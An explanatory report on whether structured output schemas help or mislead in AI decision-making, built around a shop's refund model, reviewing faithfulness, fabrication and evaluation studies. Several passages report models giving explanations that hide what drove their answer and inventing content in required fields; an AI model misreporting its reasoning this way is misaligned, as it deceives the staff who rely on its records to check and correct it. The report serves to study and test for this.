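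Most models also changed their answers to match an edited analysis more reliably when the edit introduced an error than when it corrected one, especially on RiceChem and TabFact. This is a problem for the shop, because its staff would edit analyses to correct them.

However, the falsifying edits were made to cases the model had analyzed correctly and the correcting edits to cases it had analyzed wrongly, so the cases with correcting edits were probably harder. Suppose half of the cases are easy and half are hard, and the model follows 90% of edits on easy cases and 50% on hard ones, whether the edit falsifies the analysis or corrects it. If the model's own analysis is right in 90% of the easy cases and 30% of the hard ones, it will follow 80% of the falsifying edits but only 55% of the correcting ones.

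Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured a related effect on arithmetic problems. When they counted only the problems that GLM-5.3 had originally answered correctly, the share of edits it followed appeared 7.4 points higher than when they counted all the problems. The asymmetry that Somov and colleagues found may be real, but they would have to compare cases of equal difficulty to show it.

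### Three attempted cures

In the standard prompt, Somov and colleagues did not tell the model that someone might edit the analysis. In other versions, they added this and an instruction to prefer the analysis if it conflicted with the input. In the strongest version, they told the model to treat the analysis as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH", even against common sense.

They also tried preference training on two models. For each edited analysis, they trained the model to prefer an answer that followed the edit over a "stubborn" one that kept to the original input. The table shows F_Strong.

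| Model | Benchmark | Standard prompt | Strongest instruction | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | RiceChem | 52% | 63% | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | AVeriTeC | 31% | 21% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | TabFact | 19% | 19% | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B | CRUXEval | 30% | 30% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RiceChem | 27% | 17% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AVeriTeC | 26% | 35% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TabFact | 17% | 9% | 18% |
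| Llama 3.1 8B | CRUXEval | 22% | 25% | 34% |

The strongest instruction helped in some cases and hurt in others. Averaged over all 12 models, it raised F_Strong by about three points on RiceChem and six on AVeriTeC. Some models changed much more on AVeriTeC. Three models with 14 to 70 billion parameters gained 16 to 26 points, while the largest Qwen3 model fell from 10% to 1%. That model's accuracy also dropped to zero, so its problem was more basic than a loss of faithfulness.

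Preference training worked better, but mainly for Qwen3-8B on RiceChem. Even there, the gap did not shrink. F_ID rose from 63% to 86%, so the model became better at applying the checklist with or without an edit. Llama's 12-point gain on CRUXEval is uncertain because its score varied widely across three training runs. On AVeriTeC, training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 63% to 92% without making it more likely to follow an edit.

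The third fix used a tool to work out the grade instead of letting the model write it. The model had to call the tool and pass it the checklist as a list of true and false values, and the tool applied the rule and returned the grade. The researchers tried this with eight models on all four benchmarks, and most of the gaps fell below 3 points. For Qwen3-8B on AVeriTeC, the gap fell from 41 points in the main table to 3 or less. (The paper's section on tools gives the starting gap as 63 points, which contradicts that table.) The main exceptions were two small models on RiceChem: Gemma 2 2B still had a gap of 26 points, and Falcon 3 3B had a gap of 18.

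### What the tool result measures

With the tool, the model only has to copy the analysis into the call, and the software draws the conclusion. A gap near zero therefore means that the model copied the edited list instead of restoring its own. This is useful to know for a system in which code combines the findings, but it does not show that the model would use the analysis if it had to reach the decision itself.

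The improvement also does not explain why the models failed without the tool. Somov and colleagues conclude that the gap is largely computational, meaning that models have trouble applying the rule. For CRUXEval, though, they say that the stronger models bypassed the trace and worked from the code. The tool removes both problems, so the improvement fits either explanation. On AVeriTeC, the model may also have inferred the wrong rule from the worked examples, because the printed instructions tell it to base its verdict on the checklist but do not specify how to combine the answers.

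One way to separate these explanations is to let the model draw the conclusion itself but withhold the original input. Sun and colleagues did this with their causal graphs, and their model followed the edited graph far more often when it could not see the original facts. On that task, the model could clearly apply the rule, and seeing the original facts weakened the effect of the edit.

The tool also lowered average accuracy from 49% to 28% on TabFact, from 59% to 50% on AVeriTeC and from 40% to 30% on CRUXEval, though accuracy hardly changed on RiceChem. Some of the drop may have occurred because the smaller models failed to write tool calls properly. But a tool that applies the rule exactly also turns every wrong analysis into the answer it implies, whereas a model that can still consult the input sometimes answers correctly despite a wrong analysis. Making the decision follow the sections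 is therefore worthwhile only if the sections are accurate.

### When ignoring an edit is reasonable

Suppose a shop employee examines the returned grinder, finds no crack and changes "photo_supports_claim" from "yes" to "no". The prompt still contains the customer's photograph, which shows a crack. Unless the prompt explains that the new value comes from a physical inspection, the model could reasonably treat it as a mistake and approve the refund anyway.

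Falsifying edits create this situation on purpose. The first chemistry student really had given the explanation that the edited checklist marked as missing, and a careful human grader might well have restored the point. The model could not explain such a choice because the test allowed it to write only the grade, so a sensible objection gets the same score as inattention. Ignoring a correcting edit is harder to defend, because the input supports the edit.

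When models ignore edits to their analyses, it is probably not because they suspect tampering. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that recent reasoning models are only slightly able to tell when someone has changed their reasoning. A model can return to the original input without noticing that the analysis has changed.

### Following an edit and explaining the original answer

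A model may follow an edit to a reasoning step without having used the original text in the same way. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared two kinds of change on lookup puzzles with two to six steps. When they replaced the name written in one step, Qwen3-4B gave the answer implied by the new name in 88.2% of cases. They then left the text unchanged and replaced only the model's internal activations at that step (the numbers it computes for each token) with those from a run in which the step contained the other name. The model gave the answer implied by that name in 76.9% of cases.

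The authors conclude that text edits overstate how far the original answer depended on the original step, by up to 20 points on the easiest puzzles. Staff who correct a field are editing text, so the result of a text edit is closer to what they need to know. An auditor who wants to know why the model approved a claim last month should treat that result as an upper limit on how far the approval depended on the step.

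Neither figure comes from a model like the ones the shop would probably use. Somov and colleagues tested only open-weight models and turned off hidden thinking in the ones that had it. The test is hard to repeat on hosted models because vendors generally do not let developers write part of the model's reasoning. Han and colleagues tried to get around this on math problems by presenting the flawed argument as an earlier reply in the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87% and GPT-5.1 only 13%, mostly because GPT-5.1 often treated the argument as the user's and criticized it. That is reasonable behavior, but in those cases the test measures how the model responds to someone else's argument rather than its own.

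If the shop wants staff corrections to take effect, it can use code to apply the firm requirements to the corrected fields. For anything the model still has to weigh, the shop should make a new call instead of editing the old output and asking the model to continue. The new call should label the correction as a staff finding and leave out the evidence it replaces, such as the misleading photograph.

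## How completed sections mislead

A refund record can contain every required field, pass every schema check and still be wrong. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested 21 models on extracting records from text, images and audio. On text, the models followed the schemas well, but the best one got only 83.0% of individual values exactly right. Some wrong values are misreadings. Others occur because the format requires an answer the model doesn't have, or because the model writes the sections to support a decision it has already made.

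### Invented content in required fields

If a required field has no "unknown" option, the model has no permitted way to say that the evidence is missing. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) asked 13 models the same question about the same input and changed only the output format. One kind of input was a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but no reply text. The question was how people had reacted, which nobody could know from the post.

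The models answered in prose, in JSON that allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty value in every field, or in JSON that required a sentiment from a fixed list, several themes and a representative quote. The table shows how often they invented a reaction.

| Model | Prose | JSON, "unknown" allowed | JSON, all fields required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
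| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Eight other open-weight models | 65–100% | 92–100% | 100% |

Haiku scored 0% in the last column because it refused to fill in the form in all 40 trials. Opus refused in 39 of 53. A parser would report these honest refusals as failures.

GPT-5.5 provides the clearest evidence that a format can make a model invent content. Usman draws the same conclusion about models in general, but Sonnet and eight of the nine open-weight models already invented a reaction in more than 80% of their prose answers, so the format could not raise their rates much.

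A second test used support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 chose a sentiment for the customer in all 20 trials. In one, it inferred "frustrated" from the ticket's high priority and three earlier contacts. It never invented a quote, because it could write in the text field that no quote was available. The riskiest field is therefore a required one with a fixed list of values and no "unknown" option, since the model can't indicate there that the information is missing.

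Adding an "insufficient evidence" value helped only some models. Usman ran five open-weight models with constrained decoding and a grammar that permitted either that value or an empty one. In about 200 outputs, the models never used either option for the sentiment, the themes or the quote, though they chose "insufficient evidence" 12 times for the level of controversy. Usman takes this as a sign that the models detect the option but avoid it where using it would mean giving no answer. They may instead have failed to detect that the evidence was missing, since the same five models invented reactions in 82% to 100% of their prose answers.

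Telling a model not to guess is a poor substitute for letting it enter a value that means the information is missing. In a small test with ten outputs per model, Usman told six models not to infer sentiment. When the fields were required, the instruction made no difference to four of the models, including GPT-5.5.

The inputs were artificial and covered only two subjects, and results on one did not generalize to the other. Sonnet usually invented the reaction to a post but never invented anything about a call with no transcript. When Usman supplied the transcript, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models filled in every field correctly, so the Claude models' refusals depended on the transcript being missing.

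An invented finding looks like any other finding, so the shop has to test for it. It can remove the photographs from old claims and count how often the model still describes a photograph. It should also run the same claims with their photographs included, because a model may answer "cannot tell" even when the photograph is there. *ExtractBench* (2026) scores the two errors separately. It counts a hallucination when the model supplies a value that the source lacks, and an omission when the model leaves out a value that the source contains.

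The revised refund schema permits "cannot tell" and empty lists, but it still requires the text of a policy rule. If no rule covers a claim, the model may copy the closest one or make one up. The policy rule field should also accept "no rule applies".

### Categories that do not fit

A fixed list of causes can steer a model toward a superficial diagnosis. In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (Zhou, 2026), Qwen3-8B answered questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. After a wrong answer, the model diagnosed its first mistake and tried again. In the baseline it wrote the diagnosis freely, while in the structured version constrained decoding made it choose one of five error types and write a correction rule. The types were looking in the wrong passage, missing a link between facts, inventing a fact, drawing a faulty inference and giving the answer in the wrong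 format.

The model labeled 96 of 100 first failures as formatting errors. In 58 cases, it repeated that diagnosis on every attempt. Accuracy fell from 50% with free-form diagnoses to 38% with structured ones, as 23 questions went from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.059). Zhou calls the pattern "structure snowballing".

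This is weak evidence about structured formats in general. It comes from one small model, and Zhou chose the questions based on the baseline's results. The baseline had solved 55 of them after at least one failed attempt and had never solved the other 45. (That implies a baseline score of 55%, not the reported 50%.) If the baseline solved some of the 55 by luck, a new run could get them wrong, with or without a schema.

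Many of the formatting labels may also have been correct. The answer checker required an exact match, and in one case it rejected "Three" because the expected answer was "three centuries". The structured diagnosis fixed this immediately by prescribing the full phrase, while the baseline repeated "Three". Zhou considers exact matching the main reason formatting errors dominated.

In another example, the model had to say whether the band Lawson or American Music Club had more members. In its first diagnosis, the model blamed the format. In its last, it blamed its use of the evidence and said that American Music Club probably had more members. It then correctly answered "Lawson". Zhou credits the new diagnosis with this success, but the correct answer contradicts the diagnosis's claim about which band had more members.

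A developer can spot this problem by counting labels. If nearly every case gets the same label, someone should check a sample by hand. The list of labels should include "other", with a text field for details, and the model should describe the problem before choosing a label. Zhou suggests lifting the constraints temporarily when the model repeats a correction that has already failed, but has not tested this.

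### Early errors carried forward

Later sections build on earlier ones, so an early mistake can affect the whole record. Suppose a customer writes, "This isn't what I expected. The jar is cracked." The model sets the claim type to "unwanted" instead of "damaged". It then copies the rule that customers must return unwanted goods unopened, notes that the box in the photograph is open, and denies the claim. Every step after the first follows reasonably from the wrong claim type.

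Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, found a similar pattern in free-form reasoning. They studied a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on competition math problems. A stronger model marked each step as valid or invalid, and people checked its work. More than 85% of the failures began in the first 30% of the reasoning. After that, the model typically continued at length with steps consistent with the mistake. In 43.5% of the wrong solutions, only one step was invalid.

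A reviewer who checks each section only against the previous one will therefore miss many of these errors, so reviewers need to compare each section with the original claim. Retrying from the last valid step can also help. When Zhu and colleagues had the model do this, at least one retry reached the right answer for more than 20% of the failed solutions. These results come from one small model, and nobody has shown that errors in a short refund schema follow the same pattern.

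Developers sometimes add a final section in which the model checks its own work, but *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) gives reason to doubt such sections. The researchers asked eight models to write trick questions for a psychology test without copying existing ones. When a question failed, the model wrote a critique explaining why and tried again. In 97 of 120 cases, the new attempt had the same kind of fault. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but the researchers attribute much of this to chance, since every retry was another opportunity to produce a valid question. The models were also told that their first attempt had failed, information that a refund model filling in a "self-check" field would not have.

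It is better to check the early fields with something other than the model that wrote them. Customers could select a claim type on the shop's website, and the shop's software could flag any record in which the model chose a different one. If a check or a staff member corrects an early field, the model should regenerate everything after it.

### Considerations the schema leaves out

Suppose the customer also mentions that the cracked jar cut their hand. The refund schema has fields for the damage, the policy, the photograph and the customer's history, but not for injuries. The model can complete every field accurately and approve the $84 refund without anyone at the shop learning that a product has hurt someone. The model might mention the injury in the list of open questions, but it has little reason to, because the injury raises no question about the refund.

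Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, offer a mathematical model of what happens when reasoning addresses the wrong questions. Let e be the gap between the model's current belief and the right answer. The number α, from −1 to 1, measures how well the next question targets that gap, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the model gives to the new answer. Leaving out random error, each step changes the gap as follows:

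eₖ = (1 − γα) × eₖ₋₁

Suppose the gap starts at 10 and γ is 0.5. Three well-aimed questions (α = 1) reduce it to 1.25. Three irrelevant ones (α = 0) leave it at 10, however carefully the model answers them. Three misleading ones (α = −0.5) increase it to about 19.5.

The equation is an assumption about how reasoning works. Jin and colleagues asked models to infer the hidden rules of games from records of play, and did not test the equation on fixed schemas. On one unusual chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55% to 65% of the time, while their reasoning counterparts scored below 25%. Those reasoning models, all from early 2025, chose their own questions, whereas the developer chooses the questions in a schema, so a bad choice affects every case.

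People who know that an AI system lacks information do not necessarily correct for it. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants learned that an AI system lacked crucial information about personality fit. Their final decisions matched the AI's 77.3% of the time when they saw only its answer, and 81.7% of the time when they also saw extensive reasoning. A brief version of the reasoning had nearly the same effect.

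Checking a completed record cannot reveal that the schema lacks a field. To look for gaps, the shop can have the model analyze a sample of claims in free prose and note anything that has no place in the schema. It can also review decisions that staff later overturned. An optional field for anything else staff should know would let the model record the injury, although the model would still have to recognize that it matters.

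### Justification after the decision

A model can also settle on a decision first and then write sections that support it. In one test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, and their explanations gave plausible reasons without mentioning the pattern. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) found that when a hint in the prompt changed a reasoning model's answer, the model's written reasoning usually did not mention the hint. Similarly, a refund model might approve a claim because the customer threatened to post a bad review, but cite only the photograph.

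More recent studies have tested when a model settles on its answer. One method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the final answer from the model's internal activations. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) applied probes to five small models just before the models began to reason. They measured the probes' accuracy by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The probes scored at least 0.988 on questions about social norms and anachronisms, but 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning improved the models' accuracy most.

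Cox and colleagues then altered the activations to push the models toward the opposite answer. The models often gave that answer and wrote reasoning to match. One, pushed to accept a false statement about sports, wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the stated facts were true but the conclusion did not follow from them. Staff could notice such faulty reasoning by reading the record, but would have to check the facts to find a false claim.

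Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found the same behavior in two small reasoning models deciding whether to call a tool. Probes could predict the decision before the hidden thinking began, with an AUC above 0.9. At the strongest setting, altering the activations reversed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test. In one case, a user asked for a song, but the only available tool set the volume. The unaltered model explained that it could not play music. The altered model gave reasons for setting the volume to 100 and then did so. Such experiments show that a model can rationalize a decision imposed from outside, but not how often models rationalize their decisions in ordinary use.

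How much written reasoning misleads depends largely on the difficulty of the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On questions that mostly required recall, they could predict the final answer almost from the start, well before the written reasoning revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, predictions improved more gradually as the models reasoned. The models reconsidered or backtracked almost only in responses where their internal predictions also shifted, so these changes of course probably reflected real uncertainty.

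Another method is to cut the reasoning short, as Lanham and colleagues did. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) used this method to find the sentence after which a model's confidence in its answer rose most sharply. Gemma 4 26B often reached that point after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The researchers conclude that the later text has little or no effect on the answer. gpt-oss-20b kept its answer 95% of the time when they changed 20% of the numbers in its later text, but only 72% of the time when they changed half of them, so that text still had some influence.

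Other studies found that models decide late. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that can decline to act. Three quarters of the way through the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision no better than a baseline that used only the text, but by the end the probe's AUC was 0.976. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped models after each step and found that the answer was available early in fewer than 5% of cases.

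A successful probe also does not prove that the model has decided on an answer. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained probes on the moment just before a model mentioned a wrong candidate. The probes identified the candidate it was about to name 96.6% of the time, but its final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to chance. A probe may therefore be detecting the next words instead of a settled choice. In a different model and task, however, the final answer was easier to detect than the next candidate.

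For the shop, the risk of an early decision is probably greatest on claims that look easy. A model may recognize a plainly valid claim at once and then record accurate findings, but the sections mislead when they leave out something that influenced the decision. A single record cannot show whether this has happened. An edit test can show whether the decision depends on the sections, but not what else affected it. The shop can look for hidden influences by resubmitting claims with an irrelevant detail changed, such as the customer's name or tone. If the decision changes and the detail appears nowhere in the sections, the record does not explain the decision.

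Separate calls offer some protection. The shop can ask for the findings in one call without mentioning a decision, then have code or a second call decide from the findings alone. The second call cannot respond to a threat that is not in its input. The first call might still produce findings that favor the customer, so staff should compare a sample of them with the evidence.

### How explanations affect readers

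Several experiments have tested whether explanations help people notice wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with the help of a fictional AI system. The table shows how often they agreed with the system.

| What people saw | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Agreed when the AI was right |
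|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 78.2% | 67.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% |
| Answer and sources | 68.2% | 73.4% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 76.9% | 79.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong, and less inclined to ask a follow-up question. Links to sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Agreement with wrong answers was high throughout because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

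People were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when the explanation was consistent (83.3%). A format that reduces the model's reasoning to a few fields could remove this warning sign.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether people accepted an AI's answers to science and math exam problems that they could follow but usually not solve. Half of the answers were wrong. People accepted 54.2% of the wrong answers when shown no explanation, 58.0% when shown an argument for the answer, and 46.9% when shown arguments for and against it. Each group had only 25 people, so chance could easily account for these differences. Showing the model's full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 75.0% but left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged, at 54.0%,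 although the paper warns that full reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in chains of reasoning and found that people's trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's verdict. People who missed an error often continued to trust the model. A staff member who already thinks a claim is valid may therefore be a poor reviewer of the analysis supporting it.

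These experiments tested explanations in general, so they do not show whether dividing an explanation into labeled sections makes it more persuasive. They do suggest that evidence should be easy to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) reports an experiment in which people relied less on wrong AI answers when the explanation was a highlight they could verify quickly than when it was a written passage. The shop could show the photograph and the relevant policy passage next to the model's findings. Links alone may not be enough, since 189 of the 308 people in Kim and colleagues' study never clicked one.

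## Comparing a format with its alternatives before relying on it

Published results cannot tell the refund shop how much accuracy its own format costs, because the loss depends on the model, the schema, the token limit and the claims. The shop has to run its own test, which could go in this order:

1. Collect past claims and have two members of staff decide each one from the original evidence, without seeing any model's output. A third person settles disagreements.
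2. Set some claims aside for writing the prompts. A prompt tuned on the test claims will score better on them than on new ones.
3. Run the remaining claims in four ways, with the model and reasoning effort the shop intends to use.
4. Sort the failures by cause.
5. Compare the results claim by claim.
6. Change one section at a time to see which ones affect the decisions.
7. Check the reasoning in a sample of records.

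The four runs differ only in what the model writes:

| Run | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Free-form | reasoning in any form, then a decision |
| Guided prose | answers to the format's questions in ordinary paragraphs, then a decision |
| Format | the eight fields |
| Two-pass | the free-form answer, which a second call converts into the eight fields |

If guided prose scores below free-form, the shop's questions are probably lowering the score. If the format scores below guided prose, the layout is probably the cause. The shop can reuse its free-form answers for the two-pass run, so that any difference between the free-form and two-pass scores comes from the conversion.

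The token limit should be high enough that almost no output reaches it, since truncation caused most of the loss Fan first measured for Claude Haiku. The shop should also mix the four runs instead of doing them on different days. Fan ran some experiments at different times, and Haiku's free-form score on the same kind of problem ranged from 86% to 89%.

A random sample of claims gives a realistic overall score but may include few of the cases that matter most. If 5% of claims are fraudulent, a sample of 200 will contain about ten. The shop can add more fraudulent claims and report the results on them separately.

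### Sorting the failures

An output can fail because the model decided wrongly or because the software could not read a decision. Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026), in *ArgGYM*, separated these causes in 11,671 failed answers from 20 model configurations. The tasks were logic puzzles in which rules, exceptions and priorities determine which conclusions stand, much as an exception in a refund policy can override the general rule. Their software gave each failed answer one label:

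| Cause of failure | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Output cut off | 86 | 0.7% |
| No answer section | 348 | 3.0% |
| Correct content in the wrong layout | 6 | 0.1% |
| Unreadable lines | 782 | 6.7% |
| At least one wrong judgment | 9,639 | 82.6% |
| Correct judgments, but items missing | 807 | 6.9% |
| Only the order wrong | 3 | under 0.1% |

Most failures were errors of judgment, which no parser could have repaired, but the proportion varied widely between tasks. When the models had to write a whole set of rules in formal notation, 631 of their 2,005 failures were outputs that could not be parsed.

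The shop needs similar categories for failed outputs: cut off, refused or empty, unparseable, outside the schema, and readable but wrong. If the format fails on 30 claims, a higher token limit may fix most of the failures if 20 of those outputs were cut off, but not if 20 contain wrong decisions.

A difference in how often outputs are truncated can also look like a difference in ability. After Deveci and colleagues trained a small model on their puzzles, its score on a set of graduate-level science questions rose by 5.4 points. On questions where neither version ran out of tokens, the gain was 1.9 points, which could be due to chance. The shop should report a main score that counts every failure remaining after the retries it would use in practice. A second score, covering only claims that both runs completed, helps with diagnosis but leaves out many of the longest and hardest claims.

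Code that recovers answers from broken outputs can make the categories harder to tell apart. When Fan's software could not parse an output, it took the last number in the text as the answer. If the shop searched broken outputs for the word "approve", it might find the word in a quotation from the policy rather than in the decision.

Missing outputs matter most when the measured difference is small. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested whether emotional stories sway models' approve-or-deny decisions, and whether using JSON changes the stories' effect. JSON changed it by only 0.2 points. But the free-text figure covers 2,880 runs and the JSON figure 2,765, and including the 115 missing runs could change the result by more than 0.2 points.

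### A paired test on 200 claims

Suppose the free-form run gets 180 of 200 claims right and the format gets 170:

| | Format right | Format wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form right | 163 | 17 |
| Free-form wrong | 7 | 13 |

The format loses five points. McNemar's test measures how easily chance could produce such a gap. It ignores the 176 claims on which both runs were right or both were wrong, because those favor neither. If the two were equally accurate, each of the other 24 claims would be as likely to favor one as the other, like a coin toss. The exact two-sided p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 17 to 7:

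p = 2 × [C(24, 0) + C(24, 1) + … + C(24, 7)] / 2²⁴ = 0.064

Here C(24, k) is the number of ways to choose k claims out of 24. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) used this test to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B, and computed it with a single call to Python's SciPy library. For the shop, the call would be `scipy.stats.binomtest(17, 24, 0.5)`.

The result misses the usual 0.05 threshold, but that does not show that the format is safe. A 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from about zero to about ten points, so the format might cause almost no additional wrong decisions at the shop, or about one in every ten decisions.

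Another version of the test would give a different result. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions in 9,595 scenarios and advised against the exact one because it is too cautious. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded 3.7%, even though 5% was allowed. They prefer the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Here that gives 0.064 − 0.021 = 0.043, just under the threshold. The shop should choose its version before it sees the results, but 200 claims are too few to decide with either one.

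Four runs also make six pairs, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that testing every pair raises the problem of multiple comparisons. At least one false positive is more likely with six tests than with one. The shop can choose free-form versus the format as its main comparison in advance, or it can require a p-value below 0.05/6, about 0.008, for each pair.

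McNemar's test gives a wrong payment and an unnecessary referral to staff the same weight. If wrong payments cost the shop more, it should also count them separately.

### How many claims are enough

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of cases a paired test needs. Let L be the smallest loss the shop cares about, and d the share of claims on which exactly one of the two runs is right. For an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the 0.05 threshold, the formula becomes:

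N = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (d − L²) / L²

| Loss to detect | Claims needed if d is 6% | Claims needed if d is 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 180 | 370 |
| 3 points | 520 | 1,040 |
| 2 points | 1,170 | 2,350 |

In the example, d is 24/200, or 12%, so the shop would need about 370 claims to detect a five-point loss reliably. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) reverses the calculation to find the smallest difference a given test can reliably detect. With 200 claims and the same rate of disagreement, that difference is about seven points.

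These numbers assume that the claims are independent. The shop learns less from fifty claims about one badly packed batch of grinders than from fifty unrelated claims. Kotawala compared each pair of neighboring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions. The test lacked the power to reliably separate four of the nine pairs, or six of the nine after he accounted for correlation between questions on the same subject.

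Some decisions would differ even if the shop ran the same format twice. At the rate Rao and Callison-Burch found for repeated requests, 14 to 28 of the 200 decisions would change, and the example depends on 24 decisions. The shop should therefore repeat the free-form run to see how much its results vary when the format stays the same.

Averaging over repeated runs makes a comparison less noisy. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that variation between a model's answers to the same question usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. On a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by 8 points for the difference to be statistically significant with one answer per problem, but by only 2 to 4 points with averaging. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula that accounts for the number of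 answers per question.

If the shop runs every claim five times in each format, it should work out each claim's share of correct decisions in each format and compare the 200 pairs of shares with a paired t-test. Treating the 1,000 outputs per format as separate claims would make the result look much more certain than it is.

### Removing, blanking and reordering sections

An overall score doesn't show which fields matter, so the shop can alter one field at a time and count how many decisions change and how many become wrong.

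| Change | If decisions change | If decisions stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Remove: delete the field from the schema and prompt, then run the claim again | Asking for the field affects decisions, perhaps only by changing the length of the prompt or output. | The model may not need the check, or may do it in its hidden thinking or another field. |
| Blank: give a new call the claim and the completed record, with "not recorded" in the field, and ask for a decision | The decision depends on the field's text, or the model treats the gap as a reason to refer the claim. | The model can decide without the text, perhaps by going back to the claim. |
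| Reorder: move the field and run the claim again | The field's position affects the decision. | This move makes no difference, but another might. |

These checks complement the edit test, and all of them need a fresh run of the unaltered format for comparison. *AlphaSchema* (2026), for example, removed one field at a time from 100 five-field plans for stock-trading signals before a model turned each plan into code. Every removal weakened the signals, but the scores for the complete plans came from earlier runs with a different prompt, which may explain part of the drop.

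Removing a section of the format can also improve results. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) had models restore scrambled expressions and explain them. They restored an average of 21% on the full benchmark with the explanation, and 43.5% of a sample of 200 without it. The size of the gain is uncertain because the two figures cover different inputs.

Overlapping fields can hide each other's effect. If the shop blanks "photo_supports_claim", the model can still read the same finding in "photo_shows". The shop should blank both fields together as well as separately.

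In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models often restate a removed idea later in their reasoning. The researchers therefore regenerated the text until the idea no longer reappeared, then measured the effect on the decision. After removing the fraud fields, the shop should check whether fraud turns up under open questions. Regenerating a field may also change little, because a new version often resembles the original when the surrounding text strongly limits what can go there (*Thought Anchors*, 2025).

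Macar and colleagues also found that handwritten insertions had smaller and less stable effects than sentences the model could have produced at that point. To test a different fraud finding, the shop should generate the field several times and use a version that contains that finding.

A section may also matter only because it states the answer. In one experiment in *The Last Word Often Wins*, a small Qwen model received worked solutions to math problems. Corrupting the last third of each solution lowered the model's accuracy by 76 points, but by only 4 points when the closing line stating the answer had already been deleted. If a fraud analysis ends with "so the refund should go ahead", removing the analysis tests the effect of that phrase as well as the reasoning. The shop should take such phrases out before testing whether the analysis itself helps.

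The same paper recommends testing the question with no reasoning at all. If the refund model decides just as accurately with every field blank, we learn little about the fraud field in particular from finding that it makes no difference.

### Who judges the reasoning

A correct decision can be based on a wrong finding, so someone has to check the fields as well as the decision. A model judge is cheap to run, but one that reliably spots wrong answers may not reliably identify what went wrong.

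In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 grade 2,316 math solutions written by 12 models in 11 languages. Claude judged whether each answer was correct and looked for particular causes of failure, such as noticing a necessary part of the problem and then dropping or misusing it. Native speakers judged 179 of the solutions.

Beesetty measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

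κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Claude and the native speakers had a κ of 0.932 on whether the answer was correct. They agreed on whether the failure had this cause in only 50.7% of 142 cases, when chance alone would produce 45.7%, which gives a κ of 0.09. Two other model judges' agreement with Claude was also higher on the answer (at least 0.854) than on the cause (at most 0.348).

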